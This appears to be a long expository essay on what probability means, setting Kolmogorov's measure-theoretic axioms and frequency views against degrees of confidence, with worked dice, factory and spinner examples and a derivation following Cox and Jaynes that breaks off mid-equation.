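# Probability as a Measure on Sets of Outcomes and as a Degree of Confidence in Propositions

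## What each interpretation says

Probability theory is the branch of mathematics that assigns uncertain results numbers from 0 to 1. On one interpretation, a probability is the size of a set of possible outcomes, on a scale where the set of all possible outcomes has size 1. On another, it is the degree of confidence that a rational reasoner should have in a proposition, which is a claim that is either true or false. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Savage (1972) found almost universal agreement on the mathematical properties of probability but almost none on what probability is.

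The statements "a fair die lands even with probability 1/2" and "this document is genuine with probability 1/2" use the same number, and both probabilities obey the same arithmetic, but they seem to be about different things. The first seems to be about the die, or about throws of it. Three of the six faces are even, and anyone who doubts the figure can throw the die a few thousand times and count. The document is either forged or genuine, and that does not vary from one inspection to the next, so its probability looks more like a fact about the examiner, or about the examiner's evidence.

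### The rules, written twice

The first version of the rules is about sets. It starts from an outcome space, Ω: the set of mutually exclusive results, exactly one of which occurs. For one throw of a die, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a subset of Ω that has a probability, so "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. Ω itself must count as an event, and so must the complement of any event and the union of any two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three rules for a function P on the events:

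1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).

For a finite set of outcomes, a function that obeys the finite rules from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms is a probability measure. His full theory adds a rule for infinite lists of events. If each face of a six-sided die has probability 1/6, then P(even) = 3/6. When two events overlap, the probability of the shared outcomes must be subtracted once from the sum: P(odd or less than 4) = 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, because 1 and 3 belong to both events.

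The same entry then gives the rules again for sentences of a formal language:

1. P(a) ≥ 0 for every sentence a.
2. If t is a logical truth, then P(t) = 1.
3. If a and b are logically incompatible, then P(a or b) = P(a) + P(b).

"The document is genuine or it is not" is a logical truth, so its probability is 1. Its two halves cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to 1, and an examiner who assigns probability 1/2 to "genuine" must also assign 1/2 to "not genuine".

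In the 1850s, George Boole proposed replacing each event with the proposition that it has occurred or will occur, so that the probability concerns the truth of that proposition (Psillos and Stergiou 2024, *Probability and Induction*). Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, dropped the word "event", which he considered vague, and traced the idea back to a 1794 work by Ancillon.

The two versions differ slightly in how they handle the fact that a die cannot show 2 and 4 at once. In the set version, 2 and 4 exclude each other because they are different members of Ω. Logic alone does not rule out a die showing both, so the sentence version needs an extra premise, with probability 1, that this cannot happen. With this premise, the two versions give the same answers about the die.

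Neither interpretation determines the starting probabilities. For example, a loaded die could have probability 1/2 for a six and 1/10 for each other face. These probabilities satisfy every rule, and they give a probability of 7/10 for an even number.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A on the supposition of B:

P(A|B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

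The probability that a fair die shows 1, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. In terms of sets, conditioning on an event B discards every outcome outside B and rescales the rest so that B has size 1. For propositions, "a and b" replaces the intersection, and the conditional probability is how strongly a reasoner should believe a, supposing b is true.

Since P(H ∩ E) equals both P(H|E) × P(E) and P(E|H) × P(H), a division gives Bayes' rule:

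P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

H is usually a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior probability, P(E|H) the likelihood and P(H|E) the posterior probability.

Psillos and Stergiou use the example of a factory with three machines, which make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day. Of these, 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. Before anyone checks an item for faults, the probabilities that it came from the first, second and third machine are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The probability that it is faulty is 1/6 × 0.04 + 1/3 × 0.02 + 1/2 × 0.04 = 1/30. If it is found to be faulty, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.04 × 1/2 ÷ 1/30 = 0.6 that it came from the third machine, and 0.2 for each of the others. Counting the faulty items gives the same result, since the machines make 40, 40 and 120 of them, and 120 of 200 is 0.6.

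The calculation is the same whether that 0.6 is the third machine's share of the day's faulty items or an inspector's confidence that the faulty item on the bench came from that machine.

### What carries a probability, and what it describes

People debating the meaning of probability often confuse two questions. The first is whether probabilities are assigned to sets or to propositions. The second is what the number describes, which is usually taken to be a frequency, a physical tendency, the support that evidence gives, or a person's opinion.

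A coin example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, retold by Psillos and Stergiou, shows how the two interpretations differ. You know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. What is the probability that it lands heads? One good answer is 1/2, because the evidence favours neither side. Another is "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which", because the coin's make-up has already fixed the result. If you then glimpse a head on one face, the first answer changes to 1. The physical probability was 1 all along, and now you know it. Both answers concern the same proposition, "the coin will land heads", but the numbers describe different things.

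All four combinations of carrier and subject matter have had defenders, if physical facts go in one column and evidence and opinion in the other:

| | The number describes the physical world | The number describes evidence or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **A set carries it** | John Venn: the share of male births in a class of births | Savage: a person's confidence in an event, where an event is a set of states of the world |
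| **A proposition carries it** | Lewis: the chance that a certain coin falls heads at noon | Keynes: the support that a body of knowledge gives to a conclusion |

People tend to overlook Savage's view, which treats events as sets and probability as a person's degree of confidence. His standard example is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten. There are 2¹², or 4,096, complete descriptions of the dozen, and the event "exactly one is rotten" contains 12 of them. The probability Savage puts on that event is still one person's confidence about one box of eggs, so using sets does not commit anyone to interpreting probabilities as frequencies.

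A probability assigned to a proposition need not be a degree of confidence. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis attached chance "in the first instance to propositions", and by chance he meant a feature of the world. On his view, a radioactive atom has its chance of decaying this year whatever anyone believes and whether or not other such atoms exist. Lewis also treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be), so for him the rows of the table differ only slightly, though the columns still differ substantially.

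The two questions are not wholly independent, though. Savage pointed out that on the views he called objectivistic, which tie probability to repeatable processes, a single proposition has either no probability or a probability of 1 if true and 0 if false. Loewer notes in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* that frequencies belong to types of event in types of situation, while a chance in Lewis's sense belongs to a specific event on a specific occasion. So somebody who wants a probability for this document cannot get it from a frequency without some further step, a difficulty that comes from using frequencies rather than from defining probability on sets.

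Some statisticians prefer not to choose an interpretation. In *What is probability?*, Gelman argues that probability is a mathematical concept and that long-run frequencies, bets and uncertainty are imperfect real-world models of it. Defining probability by any one of them would be like defining a line as the edge of a very straight piece of metal. He is right that the calculus doesn't belong to any single application, but obeying it is not enough to make something a probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mass and volume obey the same rules once the total is set at 1, and so does the function that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, yet nobody considers these accounts of probability. An examiner who testifies that a document is genuine with probability 1/2 must therefore mean more than that the number obeys the calculus.

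### The main positions

Philosophers have traditionally recognised five answers to the question of what the number describes.

- **Classical** (Pierre-Simon Laplace): the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases.
- **Frequency** (Venn, Richard von Mises): how often a kind of result occurs in a class of cases, either an actual finite class or an endless series.
- **Propensity** (Charles Peirce, Karl Popper): the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, or to produce it with a certain long-run frequency.
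- **Logical** (Keynes, Rudolf Carnap): the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion, whoever holds the evidence.
- **Subjective** (Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, Savage): the degree of confidence of a particular person whose opinions obey the probability rules.

With a fair die, all five can arrive at 1/2 for "even". The document divides them.

A classical theorist counts two cases, genuine and forged, and gets a probability of 1/2 that the item is genuine. But the theorist could also divide the cases into genuine, forged by the dealer, and forged by somebody else. If these three are equally possible, the probability is 1/3. The general objection is that someone ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their subdivisions, and splitting probability equally gives different results depending on which division is used.

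On a frequency view, the document must first be put into a class, such as letters sold by the same dealer, and the probability then describes that class rather than the document itself. Von Mises accepted this and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

The propensity view does no better with the question of whether an existing document is forged. Whatever tendency produced the document has already acted, and on Lewis's theory of chance every proposition wholly about the past now has chance 0 or 1. The view is stronger for future events, such as the next coin toss or the next radioactive decay. Lewis argued that chance and frequency differ even for these events. In a run of tosses with the same chance of heads, neither 0 nor 1, every possible frequency of heads has some chance of turning up, including those that differ from the chance of heads.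 That could not be so if chance and frequency were identical.

Bayes' rule raises a separate problem for propensities. The third machine in the factory has a tendency to produce faulty items, but a faulty item has no tendency to have come from the third machine, because tendencies run from cause to effect. Yet the rule gives that reverse probability as 0.6. Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities therefore do not obey the standard probability calculus. One reply is to keep propensities and change the axioms, since some systems that take conditional probability as basic do not require every conditional probability to have a reverse.

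The logical and subjective views can both assign a probability to a claim about the document, but they disagree about whether the evidence determines a single correct value. Keynes compared calling a proposition probable without naming the evidence to calling a place distant without saying from where. Once the evidence is fixed, he held, the probability is objective. Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition. If two examiners read the same file and one said 1/2 and the other 0.8, Keynes would say that at least one of them had misjudged the evidence, while Savage could accept both answers as reasonable.

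### Coherence and calibration

If two reasonable examiners may differ, it helps to have tests that a set of opinions can pass or fail. Two are standard.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some single probability measure could have produced them all. Someone who gives 0.7 to "genuine" and 0.5 to "not genuine" is incoherent, and nobody needs to know anything about the document to see it. (De Finetti tied coherence to betting: incoherent prices expose a bettor to sure loss.)

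Stated probabilities are calibrated if they agree with frequencies. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. Of the events to which the forecaster gives a 30% probability, 30% should occur in the long run. Checking this requires many known outcomes, so a verdict of 1/2 on one document provides almost no evidence about calibration, but five hundred such verdicts on different documents provide a good deal.

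A forecaster can be coherent and badly calibrated. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces every evening that the probability of rain is 0.9. These forecasts are coherent, because they follow from a probability measure that treats days as independent, each with a 0.9 probability of rain, but they overstate how often it rains year after year. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who issues forecasts day by day, and learns each result before making the next forecast, must give probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster in the example must therefore discount the bad record, however long it grows. Dawid thought this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no realistic one would be so sure.

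Forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. Suppose rain follows 60 of 100 cloudy mornings and 40 of 100 clear ones. A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 on cloudy mornings and 0.4 on clear ones, but gives "it will stay dry" 0.5 every time. The rain forecasts match the observed frequencies. The dry forecasts do too, since 40 cloudy days and 60 clear days stay dry, or 100 of the 200. Yet the two forecasts are incoherent every day, because they add up to 1.1 on cloudy days and 0.9 on clear days rather than 1.

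The example also bears on an argument, which goes back to Ramsey, that opinions that track frequencies should obey the probability rules because frequencies do. Opinions can match the frequencies in the pooled record and still break the rules. The forecaster would have to match the frequencies on cloudy days and on clear days separately, which would mean replacing the 0.5 for a dry day with 0.4 and 0.6.

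Even a coherent and well-calibrated forecaster may not be much use. As Dawid notes, someone who forecasts the long-run rate of rain every day is well calibrated. If it always rained every other day, a daily forecast of 50% would meet both standards but never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

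## Building a probability from a set of outcomes

*Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950), the English edition of a 1933 German monograph, develops probability from axioms, as mathematicians develop geometry. A geometer can prove theorems about points without deciding what a point is, and Kolmogorov likewise left open what the members of his sets represent. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces most of the mathematics to earlier authors, particularly Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet. Borel brought countable additivity into probability in 1909, and Fréchet extended measure theory (the general theory of length, area and volume) from geometrical figures to sets of any kind. Kolmogorov combined these ideas and called the result probability theory, whereas he and others had earlier treated probability as one application of a more general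 calculus.

### Two dice, from outcomes to an answer

Suppose someone throws a red die and a blue die, both fair. What is the probability that they add up to at least 10?

The first step is to define the outcome space, Ω. Each outcome is a pair of numbers, with the red die's number first, so Ω contains 6 × 6 = 36 outcomes, from (1, 1) to (6, 6).

The next step is to specify the collection of events. When Ω is finite, every subset can be an event, so there are 2³⁶ events here, or about 69 billion. One of them is {(4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4), (5, 6), (6, 5), (6, 6)}, the event that the sum is at least 10.

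One can build a probability measure on a finite Ω by giving each outcome a non-negative number, with a total of 1, and adding up the numbers in each event. The axioms permit any such numbers. Giving every pair 1/36 assumes that each die is fair and that the dice are independent. Events A and B are independent if P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B), so the pair (4, 6) gets 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

Kolmogorov thought that independence, more than anything else, had made probability a subject of its own rather than a chapter of measure theory. He also warned, with an example from Sergei Bernstein, that events can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. With the red and blue dice, the events "red is even", "blue is even" and "the sum is even" each have probability 1/2, and any two of them occur together with probability 1/4, as independence requires. But whenever two of them occur, so does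 the third, so all three occur together with probability 1/4 rather than 1/8.

The last step is to define a random variable, which is a function that assigns a number to each outcome. The name is misleading, since the function is fixed and only the outcome varies. Here the function is S(r, b) = r + b. Six outcomes have S ≥ 10, so P(S ≥ 10) = 6/36 = 1/6. In general, a function is a random variable only if, for every number x, the outcomes with values below x form an event. Otherwise "the value is below x" would have no probability. Every function on the 36 pairs meets this condition.

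### Continuous spaces and countable additivity

Suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle of circumference 1 and is equally likely to stop in any two arcs of the same length. The probability that it stops in a given arc is then the arc's length. We have to start from the probabilities of arcs, rather than adding up those of single outcomes as we could with the dice, because the probability that the spinner stops at any one point is 0.

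It also takes a stronger rule of addition. Countable additivity is the rule that if A₁, A₂, A₃, … is an infinite list of events, no two of which share an outcome, then

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Kolmogorov stated it in an equivalent form: if each event in an infinite list contains the next and no outcome belongs to all of them, the probabilities of the events approach 0.

Countable additivity determines some probabilities that finite additivity does not. Suppose we ask for the probability that the spinner stops at a rational fraction of a turn from its starting mark. The rational fractions form an infinite list and each has probability 0, so countable additivity gives the answer 0. With only finite additivity, the lengths of arcs are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1, because any finite set of arcs that covers all the rational points also covers the whole circle,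 apart from at most finitely many points.

The stronger rule also excludes drawing a positive whole number at random with the same probability for each, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity rather than to 1. Kolmogorov limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the rule because researchers had found them useful. He did not claim that experience supports it, and wrote that any observable process yields only finitely many events. Bruno de Finetti rejected the rule, and it is still disputed.

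Countable additivity also implies that some subsets of the circle cannot have a probability, as Giuseppe Vitali showed in 1905. Two points belong to the same family if a rational fraction of a turn carries one to the other, so every point belongs to exactly one family. Let V contain exactly one point from each family. Rotating V by every rational fraction of a turn, from 0 up to but not including 1, produces an infinite list of copies of V. No two copies share a point, since V would then contain two points from one family. Together the copies cover the circle, since every point is a rational fraction of a turn away from the point of V in its family.

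If V had probability p, every copy of it would too, because the spinner is equally likely to stop anywhere on the circle. The probability of the whole circle would then be p + p + p + …, which is 0 or infinite. But the whole circle has probability 1, so V cannot be an event.

The argument depends on both the fairness of the spinner and countable additivity. A spinner that always stops at the same point gives every subset a probability, either 1 or 0. With finite additivity alone, V could have probability 0 without contradiction.

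The standard remedy is to count fewer sets as events. The events are then the Borel sets, which are the arcs and everything that can be built from them by taking complements and unions of finite or infinite lists. V is not a Borel set, but almost any set that someone would think of describing is. Kolmogorov included a theorem that a countably additive assignment of probabilities to the arcs and their finite unions extends to all the Borel sets in exactly one way. He conceded that many of these sets are "ideal events" with no counterpart in the world, but defended them as aids for calculating the probabilities of real events.

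### From the axioms to actual trials

Nothing so far connects the number 1/6 with actual dice. Kolmogorov made the connection in about two pages, which he told purely mathematical readers they could skip. He began with a set of conditions that can recur any number of times, such as the throwing of two dice. Under further requirements, which he did not discuss, an event A then has a number P(A) with two properties:

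- If the conditions recur many times, one can be practically certain that the relative frequency of A will differ only slightly from P(A).
- If P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not occur on a single occasion.

The link with frequency also led him to the axioms. A relative frequency is never negative. Some outcome in Ω occurs every time, so the frequency of Ω is 1. If A and B cannot both occur, the frequency of one or the other occurring is the frequency of A plus the frequency of B. Since frequencies obey these finite rules, he found it natural to postulate that probabilities do too.

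The remark about small probabilities is a version of what later authors called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Shafer and Vovk report that Borel eventually proposed thresholds for "very small" of 10⁻⁶ for human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Four double sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,679,616, which is below Borel's human limit. Every other exact sequence of four throws has the same probability, and one of these sequences has to occur, so the principle works only for an event that somebody has singled out in advance.

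Some critics rejected Cournot's principle even then. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries held that a large gap between frequency and probability is unlikely in the same way as other unlikely events, and that it is a mistake to call it impossible. Shafer and Vovk consider this partly a quibble about words, since either way people act as though the event will not happen. They have a point, but the objection does show that Cournot's principle is a decision about how to use the theory, not a theorem. "Practically certain" also describes somebody's confidence, so even Kolmogorov's account of physical probability relies on a judgement of confidence when it is applied to data.

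### Von Mises and the collective

Kolmogorov credited much of this account to Richard von Mises, who went further and defined probability as a frequency. Von Mises held in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* that the theory's only aim is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events. His basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of results in which the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit. This limit must stay the same in any subsequence selected by a rule that uses only a result's position and the results before it.

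The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … meets the condition about limits, since the relative frequency of each digit tends to 1/2, but it is not a collective. In a collective, no rule for choosing which rounds to bet on improves the odds, and here the even-numbered terms are all 1s.

A probability is then the limiting frequency of a result within a particular collective. Yap (2022) quotes von Mises's maxim that the collective comes first, then the probability. Von Mises refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because that question does not belong to a sequence of repeated observations.

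Von Mises derived the ordinary rules of probability from operations on collectives. Suppose a player wins single games with limiting frequency p, and we group the games in threes. Because selecting games by position does not change the frequencies, one can show that the player wins at least two games in a group with limiting frequency p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.648 when p = 0.6.

The collection of events must be restricted here too. Suppose an endless sequence of spins produces a different point each time, and let A contain the points from spin 1, spins 4 to 7, spins 16 to 31 and so on, with each block four times as long as the one before. The relative frequency of A keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3 without reaching a limit. Von Mises therefore required limits only for a suitable family of subsets, and he accepted Kolmogorov's axioms as a supplement to his own definition.

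His theory had its own difficulty. For any sequence of 0s and 1s that contains infinitely many 1s, some list of positions picks out only the 1s, so no sequence can withstand every possible selection. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland showed that collectives exist if one fixes a countable set of selection rules beforehand. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a collective may still be vulnerable to a gambler who chooses how much to bet and on which outcome, as well as when to play. Shafer and Vovk hold that this refutes the claim that collectives can be the foundation of probability. Ville's result does not refute the more modest claim that many probabilities describe long-run frequencies.

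### The law of large numbers

In Kolmogorov's theory, the agreement between probability and frequency is a theorem rather than a definition. Let A have probability p on each of n independent trials, and let it occur m times. The relative frequency m/n then has an average value of p and a variance (its average squared distance from p) of p(1 − p)/n. An inequality due to Pafnuty Chebyshev limits the probability of a gap of size ε or more:

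P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p) / (nε²).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 0, so the probability that the frequency misses p by any fixed amount or more also approaches 0. This is the weak law of large numbers. For the event that two dice add up to at least 10, p is 1/6. In 100,000 throws, the probability that the frequency misses 1/6 by 0.01 or more is therefore at most 0.014. By the strong law, which Borel stated for coin tossing in 1909, the frequency converges to p with probability 1.

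Defining probability by this law, as the number that frequencies approach, would be circular, because the law's assumptions and conclusion both involve probabilities. The law gives a probability of at least 0.986 that the frequency in 100,000 throws will be within 0.01 of 1/6. If that probability is also a frequency, it must be the frequency of such results in a long series of experiments, each of 100,000 throws. But the law gives only a high probability that this new frequency will be close to the right value, and that probability would need the same definition, without end. The law also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same p, and we cannot state either assumption without already knowing what a probability is.

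The strong law has the same problem even though it gives probability 1 to convergence, as von Mises explained. Suppose we record each roll in an endless series as 1 for a six and 0 for any other face. The most familiar measure for such sequences treats each digit like a fair coin toss, and it gives measure zero to the set of sequences without a limiting frequency of 1/2. Under that measure, a fair die would almost certainly land on six half the time. To get 1/6, one must choose the measure that already gives a six probability 1/6 on each roll. Von Mises compared calling a set "measure zero" without naming the measure to saying that a length is 3 without naming the unit.

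Von Mises avoided the circularity by making the limit part of the definition of probability. But no one ever observes an infinite sequence, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. He replied that geometry uses infinite straight lines although every real line is finite. In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, Hájek attacks a closely related view, that the probability of an attribute is the limit its relative frequency would have if there were infinitely many cases. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* accepts that Hájek's arguments give good reasons not to treat such frequencies as idealizations, but holds that they give no reason not to treat them as approximations.

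Spanos (2011), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, drops von Mises's version of the frequency interpretation, bases the interpretation on the strong law instead, and tries to justify it on empirical grounds. This is closer to what statisticians do, since they propose a model with independent trials and then look for signs that the data violate it. But this defence still needs Cournot's principle to treat an event of probability 1 as one that will happen, and the strong law cannot provide that principle.

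### What speaks for this reading

Kolmogorov's construction replaced the vague notion of "equally possible cases" with explicit assumptions, and it covers discrete and continuous problems in one theory. For any random variable X, the function F(x) = P(X < x) determines the probability of every Borel set of values. F rises in eleven steps for the sum of two dice and in a straight line for the position of a fair spinner, but the same theorems apply to both. Hugo Steinhaus showed in 1923 that the theory of endless coin tossing has the same structure as that of length on the interval from 0 to 1, since a sequence of heads and tails can serve as the binary digits of a number. Borel's strong law is therefore also a theorem about the digits of numbers.

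Limit theorems of this kind are the theory's great success, but they are part of the mathematics of probability and give no reason to interpret probabilities as frequencies rather than degrees of confidence. Kolmogorov noted that an axiomatic theory has an unlimited number of concrete interpretations.

The frequency reading adds a way to test a probability against observations. If two dice add up to at least 10 with probability 1/6, then 6,000 throws should produce about 1,000 such sums, with a standard deviation of about 29. A count of 1,300 would be more than ten standard deviations too high, and anyone who accepts Cournot's principle would conclude that the dice are loaded or the throws are not independent. A confidence of 1/6 that one particular throw will total at least 10 cannot be tested this way, whatever the result.

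This advantage depends on repetition. Shafer and Vovk suggest that Kolmogorov's account of how probability relates to experience lost influence partly because later work assigned probabilities to whole histories of a system, and in many applications only one history takes place.

### Who chooses the outcome space?

Kolmogorov told experimenters to include every result they regard in advance as possible, even if some of these might never occur. He gave no method for drawing up the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the cases are "ways the coin could land", then landing on edge should presumably count alongside heads and tails.

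In a dialogue from an online discussion of probability, Barry insists that a die cannot land on six and offers Albert odds of 1,000 to 1. Barry wins the first few rolls. When the die stops on a corner against a teacup or disappears under the couch, he rolls again and Albert does not mind. Then the die shows a six, and Barry rolls again because he counts a roll only if the die clearly shows a number from one to five.

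According to the author, Albert and Barry disagree because they mean different procedures by "a die roll". Albert's procedure has the outcome space {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and Barry's has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. To find the right space, one describes the procedure in full, repeats it and looks at the results. More bets would not have helped, because people have to agree on the outcomes before they can settle a bet.

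Albert and Barry can both be right because they are using different procedures. With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6 under Albert's procedure, and each of the five permitted faces has probability 1/5 under Barry's.

As a general method, though, it leaves much to judgement. A fair die goes 20 rolls without a six about 2.6% of the time, so a run of results cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Kolmogorov's advice to include whatever seems possible is safer, because an unnecessary outcome can be given probability 0, while omitting an outcome leaves something that might happen without an assigned probability. Albert's outcome space can therefore represent both men's opinions about sixes, but Barry's can represent only his own.

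The results of a procedure can be divided more or less finely. For two fair dice, the outcomes could be the 36 ordered pairs, the 21 unordered pairs, or the 11 possible sums. All three sets give a probability of 1/6 for a sum of at least 10, provided that each outcome is assigned the correct probability. Treating the 21 unordered pairs as equally probable gives 4/21 instead, and many throws of the dice would reveal the error.

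The coarser list is sometimes inadequate, because the outcomes have to be fine enough to describe whatever you might learn, as well as to answer your question. Shafer and Vovk retell a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. One box has a gold medal in each of its two drawers, another has a silver medal in each, and a mixed box has one of each. You pick a box at random, open one of its drawers at random and find gold. The probability that you have the mixed box is 1/3, although it may seem to be 1/2 because only two boxes are still possible. Henri Poincaré's solution uses the six drawers as outcomes. Three of them hold gold, and only one of those three is in the mixed box. If the outcomes are just the three boxes, "the open drawer holds gold" is not an event, so you cannot condition on it.

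One reader of the dialogue objected that a theory of confidence needs no outcome space, because people can have opinions about propositions without having a complete list of outcomes in mind. The author replied that this only renames the problem, since one must still decide which propositions to consider.

The sentence version of the rules shows that the reader is right about the mathematics. Switching to propositions is also useful in practice, because an examiner can have confidence 1/2 that a document is genuine without listing every way someone could have forged it. But the author is right that a choice remains, since the reasoner still has to supply premises, such as that a die cannot show 2 and 4 at once. The switch would not have reconciled Albert and Barry, because they would still have disagreed about when "the die landed on six" is true.

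They differ more deeply over what can correct a bad choice. The reader allowed that someone could obey every rule of probability and still have confidence 0 in a six, or some confidence that a die will show both 1 and 2. The author wanted a procedure that would show that such opinions are mistaken. Dice have such a procedure, but for the document, someone would first have to choose one, including which other documents to examine.

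## Deriving the rules from requirements on confidence

Frequencies obey the finite rules of probability because they are proportions. An examiner's confidence that one document is genuine is not a proportion, so the reason for it to obey the same rules must be different. In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, the physicist Richard Cox (1946) proposed a reason that relies on neither repeated trials nor bets. He stated a few requirements for any sensible way of grading confidence, and argued that only the probability rules, or the same rules on a different scale, meet every requirement. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) describes the method as deriving the rules from axioms by Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

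### Jaynes's requirements

Edwin Jaynes, another physicist, made Cox's result the basis of a general theory of inference. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) avoids disputes about how human brains work by asking which rules of reasoning we would want to build into an imaginary robot. The robot considers only propositions that are definitely true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. These include "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" but not "Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than that of Berlioz".

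Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, summarise what Jaynes required of the robot:

1. It represents each degree of confidence by a real number.
2. Its numbers move as common sense expects, and small changes in the propositions produce small changes in the numbers.
3. It is consistent. The order in which it considers propositions makes no difference, it ignores nothing it knows, and it gives the same numbers whenever it knows the same things.

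Let (A|C) be the robot's confidence in A, given C. The scale could run from 0 to 100 or from minus infinity to 0, so this is not yet a probability. The argument further assumes that confidence in "A and B" depends only on the confidence in B and the confidence in A given B, and that confidence in "not A" depends only on the confidence in A.

### From "and" to the product rule

The confidence in "A and B" cannot be calculated from the separate confidences in A and in B alone. Jaynes shows this with an example in a draft chapter, *The Quantitative Rules* (1994). It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, and quite plausible that this person has black hair, and it is reasonably plausible that both are true. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue, and quite plausible that the right eye is brown, but hardly anyone has both. The separate confidences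 are similar in the two cases, but the joint confidences are very different.

Four numbers might matter: the confidence in A, in B, in A given B, and in B given A. There are eleven ways to choose two or more of them. Jaynes cites Myron Tribus for a case-by-case check that nine of the eleven violate common sense in some extreme case. The two that survive are the same rule with A and B exchanged:

(A and B|C) = F((A|B and C), (B|C)).

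Nothing is known about F yet, except that it is continuous and increases with each of its two inputs. (It may stay constant when the other input represents impossibility.)

Now take three propositions. Suppose an examiner with evidence D wants to know how confident to be that a letter's paper is old (C), its ink is old (B) and it is genuine (A). Let x be the confidence in A given B, C and D, let y be the confidence in B given C and D, and let z be the confidence in C given D. The examiner can combine B with C first and then bring in A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or the examiner can combine A with B first and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are the confidence in the same proposition on the same evidence, so consistency requires

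F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation. It excludes many functions that might otherwise look reasonable, such as the average of the two inputs. If x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and z = 0.2, averaging gives F(F(x, y), z) = 0.425 but F(x, F(y, z)) = 0.575.

Multiplication satisfies the equation, and so does addition, but addition is only multiplication on another scale. Someone who measured confidence by the logarithm of probability would add where everyone else multiplies. The general solution has the same form. There is always a rescaling w, continuous and either always increasing or always decreasing, such that

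w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

Jaynes gives Cox's proof, which assumes that F is differentiable:

1. Let G(x, y) be the rate at which F changes with its second input divided by the rate at which it changes with its first. Differentiating the associativity equation shows that G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not depend on y.
2. G must therefore have the form r × H(x)/H(y), for some function H and some positive constant r.
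3. Integrating gives w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)ʳ, where w(x) is the exponential of the integral of 1/H(x).
4. If we put this back into the associativity equation, z contributes w(z) to the power r² on one side and to the power r on the other. So r = 1.

Jaynes cites an eleven-page proof by János Aczél for functions that are continuous but need not be differentiable. Jaynes considered it harmless to assume differentiability, because he would have rejected the whole theory if it had led to a non-differentiable function.

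The result is the product rule, w(A and B|C) = w(A|B and C) × w(B|C). This rule also fixes the ends of the scale. If A is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as B for any B, so multiplying by w(A|C) changes nothing and w(A|C) must be 1. A similar argument shows that impossibility has the value 0 or infinity. Jaynes chose 0, which loses no generality because replacing w with 1/w converts one scale to the other.

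### From "not" to the sum rule

Let S be the function that turns w(A|C) into w(not A|C). It decreases from S(0) = 1 to S(1) = 0. Since "not not A" is A, applying S twice must give back the original number. Many functions meet these conditions, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x), but not all of them are compatible with the product rule.

Suppose it is certain that at least one of A and B is true, with w(A) = 0.8 and w(B) = 0.5, and let w(not X) = S(w(X)), where S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x). Then w(not B) = 1/3. Since A must be true if B is false, w(A and not B) is also 1/3. The product rule then gives w(not B|A) = (1/3)/0.8, or about 0.417, so w(B|A) is about 0.412 and w(A and B) is about 0.329. But if we start from "B and not A" instead, the same steps give about 0.318 for w(A and B). With S(x) = 1 − x, both calculations give 0.3.

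If x = w(A|C) and y = w(B|C), the requirement that the two routes agree is

x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

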